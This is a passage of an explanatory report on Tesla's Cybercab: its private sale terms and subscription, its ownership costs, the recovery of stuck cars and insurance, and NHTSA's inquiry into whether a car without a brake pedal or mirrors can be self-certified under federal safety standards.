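Tesla first looked for outside buyers among businesses. On 3 September, the day paid Cybercab rides began, it published an online form for companies interested in its robotaxi business. According to Teslarati, the form offered four categories: buying Cybercabs for a fleet, providing hubs and other infrastructure, working together on events, and "other". Companies could not place orders through the form, but a Tesla representative would follow up with anyone who expressed commercial interest.

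Dow (2026), in *Tesla opens search for Cybercab fleet sales*, complained that Tesla was inviting other companies to make money from its driving software before giving FSD owners the same opportunity, which it had promised them. The complaint was fair, but a fleet company is an easier first customer. It can employ people to clean, charge and retrieve the cars, and one contract can cover hundreds of them.

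In October, Moravy said he aimed to get the first Cybercabs to customers by the end of the year, but he did not make clear what kind of customer he meant. Moon (2026) reported in *Tesla plans to start selling Cybercabs by the end of the year* that Tesla wanted to sell to other transport companies. Hogan expected Tesla to sell to private customers, who would more or less be beta testers. The September form made Moon's interpretation reasonable at the time.

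Late on 13 November, Tesla announced that it was inviting "select customers" to buy a Cybercab for "personal use" (Moon, 2026, *Tesla starts taking Cybercab orders for personal use*). The first buyers are therefore private people. Their contracts ban paid use without Tesla's permission, which makes them useless to an ordinary taxi company. Tesla may still sell to fleets under separate contracts.

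According to Klender (2026), *Tesla Cybercab goes on sale for $29,990, slated for December deliveries*, the car costs $29,990, and buyers must also take an "Autonomy Subscription" at $299 a month, with the first month included in the price. They must also pay a non-refundable $1,000 deposit. The ordering page showed deliveries in Austin, with a target of December. Tesla has not said how it chooses whom to invite, and TechSpot notes that it does not guarantee the delivery date. A buyer who cancels an order after Tesla delays it could therefore lose the $1,000, unless the contract or consumer law allows a refund.

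The low price matters to Musk partly because, at the Cybercab's unveiling in 2024, he described a $30,000 car that owners could send out as a taxi while they slept or worked. He did not mention a subscription. The YouTuber Marques Brownlee promised to shave his head if Tesla delivered one for under $30,000 before 2027. Musk mocked Brownlee after orders opened, and Brownlee replied that his hair was probably safe. The sticker price is $10 below Brownlee's limit, but any owner who keeps the car on the road for a second month will have paid $30,289 before tax.

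On 3 December Musk said Tesla would sell "a few" Cybercabs that month and expand sales during 2027. As of 4 December, no customer was known to have received one. A single delivery would meet Moravy's goal, but most people who want a Cybercab will still have to wait until 2027.

### Why Tesla plans to keep most of them

Musk intends Tesla to own the vast majority of Cybercabs and sell rides in them. Hogan thinks this makes sense because a taxi service has to charge, clean and maintain its cars and match them to riders, all of which is easier with dedicated taxis. Tesla's competitors work the same way.

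By a rough calculation, a private buyer would pay Tesla about $47,600 for a Cybercab over five years, or $26 a day, and Tesla would have to spend some of that on upkeep. To make keeping the car worthwhile, Tesla would need to earn at least $26 a day from fares after paying for charging, cleaning and insurance, which a private owner would cover herself. A busy taxi should easily earn that much, but Tesla would do better to sell a car that sits parked for lack of passengers.

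Tesla does not seem short of cars. It says it has 1,000 or more in Texas, and the tracker counted only 278 in mid-November. Even if some of the others are not ready for use, Tesla could evidently spare more than "a few" for buyers, so unfinished software and the work of supporting owners are more likely than production to be limiting sales this month.

The balance could shift if production grows as Musk hopes. He eventually wants Tesla to build one Cybercab every ten seconds, or more than three million a year if the line never stopped. Tesla would need an enormous taxi business to use most of them. Musk also forecast at the December meeting that the Cybercab would eventually bring in about 15% of Tesla's revenue and Optimus robots around 80%. Neither figure shows how many cars private buyers would get.

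### What the buyer agrees to

Klender (2026), in *Tesla Cybercab ownership will come with plenty of strings attached*, argues that the restrictions change what "owning" the car means. Muller (2026) gives the fullest account of them in *Tesla's Cybercab*, an Axios report based on the sales agreements. A customer can buy a Model Y without agreeing to most of these restrictions.

| | Private Cybercab | Model Y with FSD (Supervised) |
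|---|---|---|
| Monthly software fee | $299, compulsory | $99, optional |
| Where it can go | Parts of eight cities | Anywhere the owner can drive |
| Lending it to someone | Owner must ride along, unless Tesla allows an exception in its app | Owner decides |
| Earning money with it | Only with Tesla's authorisation | Owner can drive for services such as Uber |
| Selling it | Only with Tesla's permission | Owner decides |
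| If the owner stops paying the fee | She cannot use it on public roads | She drives it by hand |

Potter's *Tesla Cybercab Orders Open At $29,990. Subscription Is Mandatory* lists the eight cities as Austin, Dallas, Fort Worth, Houston and San Antonio in Texas, and Miami, Orlando and Tampa in Florida. The car works only in the parts of those cities that Tesla supports, and Tesla can change the boundaries. The taxis' service areas have mostly grown so far, but an owner has no guarantee that her street will stay in the supported area. If private Cybercabs are also limited to the taxis' hours, which were 6 am to 10 pm in September, she could not rely on hers to take her home after 10 pm.

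The rule on lending applies even within a household. A husband could not take his wife's Cybercab to the dentist on his own unless Tesla had approved it. Muller finds that sending the empty car to collect a teenager, which is among the most obvious uses for a self-driving car, is also restricted or needs Tesla's approval. The car has only two seats, so it cannot carry a parent and two children.

TechSpot reports that the terms rule out ride-hailing, delivery work and even Tesla's own taxi network. Muller says they forbid these activities without Tesla's authorisation. The two accounts are compatible if Tesla is not yet authorising anyone. Under Muller's version, owners could join the network later without a new contract.

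An owner who sells or transfers the $30,000 car without permission faces a penalty of at least $50,000. Tesla put a similar clause in early Cybertruck contracts to stop buyers from reselling a scarce vehicle at a profit, but it covered only the first year. Muller mentions no time limit for the Cybercab. Tesla might struggle to collect the penalty, because American courts often refuse to enforce a sum that punishes a buyer instead of estimating the seller's loss. But Tesla can also disable the car remotely without going to court.

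### If the subscription stops

An owner can lose the use of her Cybercab by cancelling the subscription or missing payments. Tesla can also suspend the driving software if she breaks the agreement. In each case she still owns the car but, according to TechSpot, can no longer use it on public roads. Tesla gives no partial refund for the rest of the month, even when Tesla cut off the service.

This leaves the owner in a weak position if Tesla raises the fee. Tesla has to give only 30 days' notice of an increase, and it treats continued use of the service after a rule change as acceptance. A Model Y owner can cancel FSD and drive the car herself, but a Cybercab owner who cancels cannot use the car and needs Tesla's permission to sell it. Economists call this a hold-up problem, in which one side can demand better terms once the other has spent money it cannot recover elsewhere.

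Musk has suggested that the fee will fall. He wrote on X that $299 was "too high" and that the fee should be $115, or closer to the $99 that other owners pay for FSD. This is encouraging for buyers because Musk runs Tesla, but his post does not bind the company, and the agreement as reported puts no upper limit on the fee.

Tesla might also have to stop every Cybercab at once, for example because of a software fault or a regulator's order. NHTSA is already examining whether the car meets federal safety standards. Model Y owners could go back to driving by hand while Tesla dealt with the problem, but Cybercab owners would need another way to get to work. A household that had kept an ordinary car could cope much more easily than one that had sold its car to buy a Cybercab.

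### Who pays after a crash

Tesla requires Cybercab owners to buy their own insurance, although they do none of the driving. Muller found it unclear which insurers would cover a privately owned driverless car, or how Tesla and the owner would divide responsibility after a crash.

A Cybercab owner should have a stronger defence if sued over a crash than a Model Y owner whose car drives for Robotaxi. Injured people usually sue a car's owner for driving badly, lending the car to a dangerous driver or failing to maintain it. A Cybercab owner cannot drive the car, and Tesla's subscription covers the tyres and routine maintenance. She could still be at fault if she ignored a warning from the car or skipped a service appointment. Otherwise, Tesla would seem to bear most of the blame for a crash the Cybercab caused, unless she signed a clause that shifted it to her.

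She would still need insurance, because Texas requires it for any car on the road and because the car could still be stolen or damaged by hail. After a crash, her insurer might pay the injured person first and then try to recover the money from Tesla. Insurers have little data on private Cybercabs because none are in use, so early owners may find few companies willing to quote, or may pay higher premiums.

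### Recovering a stuck car

If one of Tesla's Model Y taxis gets stuck, anyone with a driving licence can drive it out of the way, but a Cybercab passenger can only ask for help.

Musk said on 3 December that Tesla's staff currently move stuck vehicles remotely. An employee looks through the car's cameras and steers it until the software can take over again. This requires a data connection good enough for live video and an employee who is free to help. It also carries some risk, since employees were steering remotely in five of the taxi crashes described earlier.

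If remote driving fails, someone has to go to the car. InsideEVs noticed a place to connect or mount a controller on a test Cybercab, and Potter mentions scrutiny of a hidden joystick. Tesla workers could presumably use such a device to move a car a short distance. A car with a broken motor or a dead computer would still need towing, which the subscription covers.

Musk said Tesla had not finished the software that would let owners recover a stuck car themselves. Owners will need it more often than one would expect from the taxi fleet's record, because a car at someone's home has to make small, awkward movements that taxis avoid. The Cybercab might stop halfway into a garage because a bicycle is in the way, or block a neighbour's drive. Calling a remote employee to move the car two metres would be slow and, with thousands of owners, expensive.

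The tool could be a version of Summon, a feature that lets owners of other Teslas move their cars at low speed from a phone. That would deal with the bicycle, but it would make the owner the driver for those few metres. If she backed the car into the plumber's van, she would struggle to blame Tesla's software. The tool would not help on a fast road, where an owner standing beside a stopped car with a phone might be in more danger than if she had waited for Tesla.

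Remote help could also fail in an underground car park with no signal. Potter's article on the order page pictures a Cybercab with Starlink, the satellite internet service from Musk's SpaceX. Starlink might help where mobile coverage is poor, but not underground. Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* is for taxi passengers, and Tesla does not present it as complete documentation. An owner will need fuller instructions for moving a car that has stopped responding because, unlike a passenger, she cannot leave it and order another.

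Tesla should be able to support a few Cybercab owners in one city even without a finished tool. Its remote staff already look after hundreds of taxis, and its Austin workers could drive to a customer's house. So the missing tool is a much better reason to sell only a few Cybercabs than to sell none.

### What a Cybercab costs over five years

The first month of the subscription comes with the car, so five years require 59 further payments:

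$29,990 + (59 × $299) = $47,631

This total leaves out tax, insurance and charging. TechSpot points out that it is more than the price of a new Model 3 or Model Y, both of which an owner can drive anywhere in the country. That comparison is a little unfair to the Cybercab, because only the Cybercab's total includes five years of software and maintenance. FSD at $99 a month for 60 months would add $5,940 to the cost of a Model 3 or Model Y, and tyres and servicing might add $2,000. On those assumptions, the Cybercab would be cheaper only if the other car cost more than about $39,700 to buy. The other car's owner could also sell it freely after five years, perhaps for $15,000 or more.

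A buyer inside a service area could take Tesla's taxis instead. At the hypothetical fare of $1 a mile used earlier, $47,631 would pay for 47,631 miles, or about 26 miles a day for five years.

| Monthly fee from the second month | Five-year outlay | Daily travel that would cost as much by taxi at $1 a mile |
|---|---|---|
| $99 | $35,831 | 20 miles |
| $115 | $36,775 | 20 miles |
| $299 | $47,631 | 26 miles |
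| $399 | $53,531 | 29 miles |

Few people travel 26 miles every day without leaving a service area, and the owner would also have to pay for insurance and charging. At $1 a mile, most buyers would therefore spend less by hailing a Robotaxi. Fares of $2 a mile would halve the distances in the table and make ownership reasonable for a regular commuter. Some people would also pay extra to have a car always outside with their own child seat and umbrella.

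Potter calculates that the total cost over ten years would be about $65,600 if the fee stays at $299. Keeping the car that long spreads the purchase price over more years, but it assumes that Tesla will still support the car's computer in 2036. When Tesla gave up on unsupervised driving for HW3 cars, owners could still drive them by hand. If Tesla ever gave up on it for the Cybercab's computer, owners would need a replacement to keep using their cars at all.

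### One buyer inside the service area and one outside

Suppose two women in Austin each buy a Cybercab. One lives two miles inside the service area's boundary and the other lives two miles outside it. Both work downtown, inside the service area.

The woman inside the boundary can read on the way to work and have the car take her to the supermarket in the evening. She may occasionally have to wait for remote help. For these trips she has what Musk has promised Tesla owners since 2016, probably months before any Model Y owner gets it. As long as the software for personal use works, Dow's argument is wrong about her.

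She will have trouble when she wants to leave town to visit her parents in San Antonio, about 80 miles away. The Cybercab's range of roughly 290 to 300 miles is enough for the round trip on one charge, and San Antonio is on Tesla's list of supported cities. But the car is allowed to drive only inside the service areas, and the highway between the two cities runs through places that neither area is likely to cover. Until Tesla connects the two areas, she will need another car for the trip.

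The woman who lives two miles outside the boundary cannot use her Cybercab from home. Anderson (2026), in *Tesla Opens Cybercab Orders To Private Buyers, With Prices Starting At $29,990*, reports that the car works only in Robotaxi zones. She could rent a parking space inside the zone, but she would need another car to get there and could simply drive that one to work. The Cybercab will be useless to her until Tesla moves the boundary, whatever happens in the second quarter of 2027.

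Tesla would presumably check her address before inviting her to buy. The first woman seems more likely to end up in the same position, because she might change jobs and move house, or Tesla might redraw the map. She would then have to choose between paying $299 a month for a car she could not use from home and asking Tesla's permission to sell it.

Both women might do better to wait. If Tesla eventually offers unsupervised driving for private trips in the Model Y, the car could drive itself downtown and its owner could drive the rest of the way. But that may come well after the second quarter of 2027, and until then a Model Y owner will have to watch the road on her own commute. For someone who rarely leaves central Austin and wants to stop driving now, having to wait is the best reason to buy a Cybercab instead, provided she can also afford another way to travel when it stops working.

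## Whether Tesla may legally sell the Cybercab to the public

Tesla is offering the Cybercab for sale based on its own declaration that the car meets federal safety standards. If the declaration is wrong, the sales are illegal, however well the car drives. NHTSA began examining the declaration on 3 September 2026 and had announced no finding by early December.

### How self-certification works

In the European Union, an authority has to approve a new model before the maker can sell it. The United States relies on the maker instead:

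1. NHTSA writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, a numbered set of rules on equipment such as brakes, lamps and mirrors, and on how well a car protects people in a crash.
2. The maker works out which standards apply to its car, checks that the car meets them, and certifies this on a label attached to each one.
3. The maker starts selling, without waiting for NHTSA to agree.
4. NHTSA may later test the car or ask for the maker's evidence. If the car fails a standard, the maker has to stop selling it and recall those already sold.

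Tesla also self-certifies the Model Y. Stan (2026), in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*, points out that Tesla did not invent this process as a shortcut, and that the dispute is over whether the process covers a car without controls that the standards specify.

Federal law prohibits a company from selling a non-compliant car, making one for sale, offering one for sale or introducing one into interstate commerce. The last prohibition probably covers a commercial taxi fleet. If the Cybercab does not comply, Tesla was therefore probably breaking the law before it took its first private order in November.

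The law also forbids a manufacturer from certifying a car if, "in exercising reasonable care", it has reason to know that the certificate is false or misleading. *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (Lambert, 2026) reports that NHTSA quoted this passage to Tesla. If Tesla took reasonable care but the certificate was still wrong, it would not have broken this rule, but it would still have to recall the cars.

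### Zoox asked for an exemption

A maker whose car fails a standard can ask NHTSA for a temporary exemption. NHTSA publishes the application, takes public comments and may attach conditions if it grants the exemption. An exemption granted on the grounds Zoox used covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year and lasts up to two years, and the maker can apply to renew it.

In 2022 Zoox took the approach Tesla is taking now and self-certified a carriage-style taxi with no steering wheel or pedals. Zoox argued to NHTSA that it had designed the vehicle to comply with the existing federal standards. According to InsideEVs, NHTSA inspected the vehicle and found that it did not comply in several respects. In 2025 Zoox instead obtained an exemption for demonstration rides, which ended the investigation. Just Auto reports that Zoox also had to remove or cover any claim that its vehicles met all the federal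 standards.

Zoox then applied for an exemption to run a commercial service, and NHTSA (2026) took comments on the application until 10 April. NHTSA granted an exemption from parts of eight standards, which runs from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028. In granting it, NHTSA (2026) accepted that the vehicle was at least as safe overall as one that met every standard. NHTSA also kept close control through "Operational Authorizations" that it may expand as Zoox's driving software matures.

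Tesla has not applied for an exemption. One obvious reason is the limit of 2,500 cars a year, which is only 2% of the capacity Tesla has installed for the Cybercab. An application would also undermine Tesla's position, because the company would be asking NHTSA to excuse the car from standards Tesla says it already meets. Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) describes the company as betting that its interpretation will survive, or that Washington will change the rules before the disagreement matters.

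### Audit query AQ26002

NHTSA opened its audit query with a one-page document, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), on the day paid Cybercab rides began. An audit query is a request for information about how a company has met its legal duties, and does not mean that NHTSA has found a violation.

NHTSA estimates that the inquiry covers 1,000 vehicles. Tesla had reportedly built only a few hundred by late October, so the estimate may include cars it had yet to make. NHTSA notes that the Cybercab lacks "permanently attached, conventional manual controls", and wants to examine the process and technical data behind Tesla's certification. It is also asking how much the certification depends on Tesla's decision that some standards are "inapplicable to the Cybercab".

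That last question could decide the inquiry. NHTSA can usually test a car to check Tesla's claim that it meets a standard, but if Tesla says the standard does not apply, testing can't resolve the dispute and the two sides have to argue about what the rule means.

### Does a driverless car need a brake pedal?

Standard 135, which covers the brakes of light vehicles, requires that the service brakes, which stop a moving car, "be activated by means of a foot control."

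Tesla has not published its reasoning, but it could reasonably argue that the brake pedal requirement does not apply to the Cybercab. The foot control is there so that a driver can stop the car, and federal rules define the driver as the occupant sitting immediately behind the steering control. Nobody in a Cybercab fits that definition. The car would still have to meet the limits on stopping distance. Read literally, the rule would put a pedal in front of a passenger, who might stamp on it in fast traffic. NHTSA has proposed dropping the requirement, so it evidently agrees that the pedal serves no purpose in such a car.

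The opposing argument is that the sentence requiring a foot control does not mention a driver or make an exception for a car without one. In 2016 NHTSA told Google that self-driving software could count as the driver under several standards, but that the foot-control rule would need amending. The exemption process also supports this reading. Congress created it partly for cars that are as safe as others but fail a standard, and it capped how many could be exempted. The cap would achieve little if a maker could decide for itself that a standard did not apply. NHTSA would also have less reason to propose removing the pedal requirement if it already did not apply to driverless cars.

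NHTSA seems to have the better argument about the pedal. Tesla's case is stronger on mirrors, because Standard 111 specifies the view that a mirror must give from the driver's eye position, and a Cybercab has no such position. But a car must meet every applicable standard to be compliant, so Tesla needs to be right about all of them.

### The 21 questions and Tesla's answer

On 10 September NHTSA followed the audit query with a special order, which is a legal demand for answers under oath. Lambert reports penalties of up to $139 million for failing to answer fully and truthfully. Carscoops' *NHTSA Wants Tesla To Explain What Made Cybercab Street Legal* describes several of the order's 21 requests. Tesla had to explain how the car satisfies the foot-control rule and how it complies without an exemption. It also had to hand over any evidence that the car fails a standard, including results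 from tests that Tesla considered invalid.

In three of the requests, NHTSA asked whether a person can drive a Cybercab by attaching temporary controls, and whether Tesla relied on such controls when it certified the car. The order does not establish that Tesla did so. If it did, Tesla could argue that the car had a foot brake when it was certified. This defence looks weak because a car must comply when the maker sells it, and another federal rule forbids makers to disable required safety equipment. Tesla would have to explain why removing the pedal before delivery did not break both rules.

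Tesla's answers to NHTSA were due on 30 September. Tesla asked for eight more weeks, but NHTSA gave it 30 days, until 30 October. A week before the new deadline, EconoTimes' *U.S. Safety Agency Sets Oct. 30 Deadline for Tesla Cybercab Answers* (2026) reported that NHTSA had announced no finding against the car.

Tesla did answer, but *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reported on 6 November that the public version was one sentence: "The entirety of this file is confidential business information." Companies routinely withhold designs and test results, so the claim does not suggest that Tesla's answers are weak. But it is hard to see how an explanation of why a published rule does not apply could be a trade secret. NHTSA can reject all or part of a confidentiality claim, so it could still release some of the file.

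Tesla opened private orders two weeks after the deadline, so its first buyers must decide whether to buy a $29,990 car without seeing the company's legal case for selling it. NHTSA has no fixed date for a decision. Its dispute with Zoox lasted about two years before Zoox agreed to seek an exemption. If this one takes as long, Tesla could be selling Cybercabs throughout 2027 before the question is settled.

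### How far NHTSA has got with rewriting the standards

NHTSA may change the rules before it reaches a decision. When it announced the inquiry in September, the agency said it had begun work on eight changes to its standards and hoped to finish them "in the coming months". Existing standards would remain in force until then.

The eight standards in Zoox's exemption suggest which standards a car without manual controls may fail, but they are only a rough guide for Tesla because the Cybercab's seats, windows and body differ from those of Zoox's vehicle.

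| Standards in Zoox's exemption | Subject | State of the rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| 103 and 104 | Clearing and wiping the windscreen | Changes proposed by June 2026 |
| 135 | Brakes, including the foot control | Change proposed in June 2026 |
| 108 | Lamps and indicators | Work under way by September |
| 111 | Mirrors and rear visibility | Work under way by September |
| 201, 205 and 208 | Interior impacts, glass and crash protection | Not among the changes NHTSA named |

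The proposal on brakes is the most relevant to the Cybercab. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs* describes a plan to no longer require hand and foot brake controls in vehicles that no human will ever drive. These vehicles would still have to stop within the same distances, but NHTSA would test them differently. Cars with manual controls would still have to meet all the existing requirements. Stan reported in September that the change was due later in 2026, but NHTSA had apparently not published a final rule by early December.

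Even after a final rule on brakes, the requirements for mirrors and turn signals would remain. Rivers notes that NHTSA also asked Tesla about turn signals, which must currently cancel when the driver turns the steering wheel back.

The timing matters for early buyers too, because a new standard normally covers only cars built after it takes effect. A Cybercab delivered this month must meet the standards in force when Tesla built it. NHTSA would probably not pursue a missing pedal after abolishing the requirement for one, but the first owners would be relying on the agency not to enforce the old rule.

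### Why the inquiry does not set the date for other Teslas

A Model Y has pedals, mirrors and a steering wheel even when it drives itself, so the inquiry's central question does not apply to it. Waymo has put thousands of driverless cars on the road without an exemption like Zoox's because the cars keep their manual controls. For an ordinary Tesla, the main legal obstacles are the state rules described earlier.

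The federal standards also do not cover how well software drives. In its decision on Zoox, NHTSA acknowledged that "there are no performance requirements" for a system that replaces the human driver, according to Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026). Rob Grant, a former executive at the self-driving company Cruise, told Axios that this would help Tesla to self-certify, because its camera-only system could not count against it at that stage. Cathy Chase, who leads a road safety group, objected that the government was helping to put driverless cars into mass deployment without evidence that they are safe.

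If driving software turns out to be dangerous, NHTSA can treat the fault as a safety defect. Zoox recently recalled its software over how its taxis handled heavy smoke, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*. NHTSA could use the same power against unsupervised driving in a Model Y, but that would be a separate case from AQ26002.

Tesla could still release unsupervised driving for the Model Y in the second quarter of 2027 if it lost the argument over selling the Cybercab, and winning would not make the software ready any sooner.

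### What each outcome would mean for an owner

| Outcome | Further sales | A Cybercab that a customer already owns |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA closes the inquiry without action | Continue | No change |
| Tesla obtains an exemption | Up to 2,500 cars a year, with conditions | Lawful if the exemption reaches back to cars already built |
| Tesla has to recall the car | Stop until Tesla can build a compliant version | Free repair, replacement or partial refund |
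| Sales stop while the dispute continues | Stop | The owner keeps the car, and depends on Tesla to keep supporting it |

Closure would be the best result for an owner, although it would not be a ruling that the car complies, and NHTSA could return to the subject if new evidence appeared. Closure seems most likely if the new standards arrive first. Moravy said on Tesla's July earnings call that NHTSA was a partner, Axios reports, and the agency clearly wants cars without pedals on the road eventually.

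An exemption would be harder to apply to privately owned cars than to a company's fleet. NHTSA has announced a rule that would let its administrator extend exemptions to vehicles built before the grant, which would help anyone who already had a Cybercab. But the exemption's conditions might limit where the car could go or who could use it, in addition to Tesla's own limits. Zoox owns its whole fleet and can apply a new condition quickly, whereas Tesla would have to impose one on customers who had bought the car under different terms.

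Tesla could stop sales itself, or a court could order it to stop at the government's request. The federal ban applies to companies that make and sell new cars, so it would not prevent private owners from driving or reselling a non-compliant car they had bought in good faith. They would still need Tesla's software and remote staff to use a Cybercab, however. With a few dozen private cars on the road and no prospect of selling more, Tesla might prefer to buy them back.

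Tesla would have to recall the Cybercab if it admitted that the car fails a standard, or if NHTSA made a final decision that it does. Tesla could contest NHTSA's decision in court. It could also ask NHTSA to rule that the failure has no real consequence for safety. If NHTSA agreed, Tesla would not have to recall the cars already sold for that failure, but it would still need an exemption or a rule change before selling more cars with it.

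In a recall, Tesla would have to notify owners and provide a free remedy. The law lets the manufacturer choose between repairing the car, replacing it with an identical or reasonably equivalent one, and refunding the purchase price less a reasonable amount for depreciation. Most recalls end in a repair. When Tesla recalled 173 Cybertrucks in 2026 because their wheels could come loose, it offered to replace the brake rotors, hubs and lug nuts, according to NHTSA (2026).

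Tesla fixes many faults with software updates, but it can't add a missing brake pedal that way. It could perhaps fit mirrors and some kind of foot brake, but a turn signal that cancels with the steering wheel would require adding a steering wheel. A replacement car would also have to comply, which rules out another Cybercab of the same design. Tesla might offer the owner a Model 3 or Model Y if NHTSA accepted it as reasonably equivalent, but someone who bought a Cybercab because she cannot drive would not benefit until those cars could drive themselves.

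If Tesla chose to repair the car but did not fix it adequately within 60 days of receiving it, the law would presume that the repair had taken too long. Tesla would then normally have to replace the car or refund the owner.

The refund could be well below what the buyer had spent. If a recall came after a year and Tesla deducted 20% for depreciation, she would get back $23,992 of the $29,990 price. She would also have paid $3,289 in subscription fees, which the recall law does not mention. She could recover those only if Tesla chose to refund them or through a claim under her contract or state consumer law. She generally could not sue under the federal safety law to force a recall. Buying back 100 cars would cost Tesla less than $3 million, so selling only a few Cybercabs at first also limits its potential losses if NHTSA rejects its certification.
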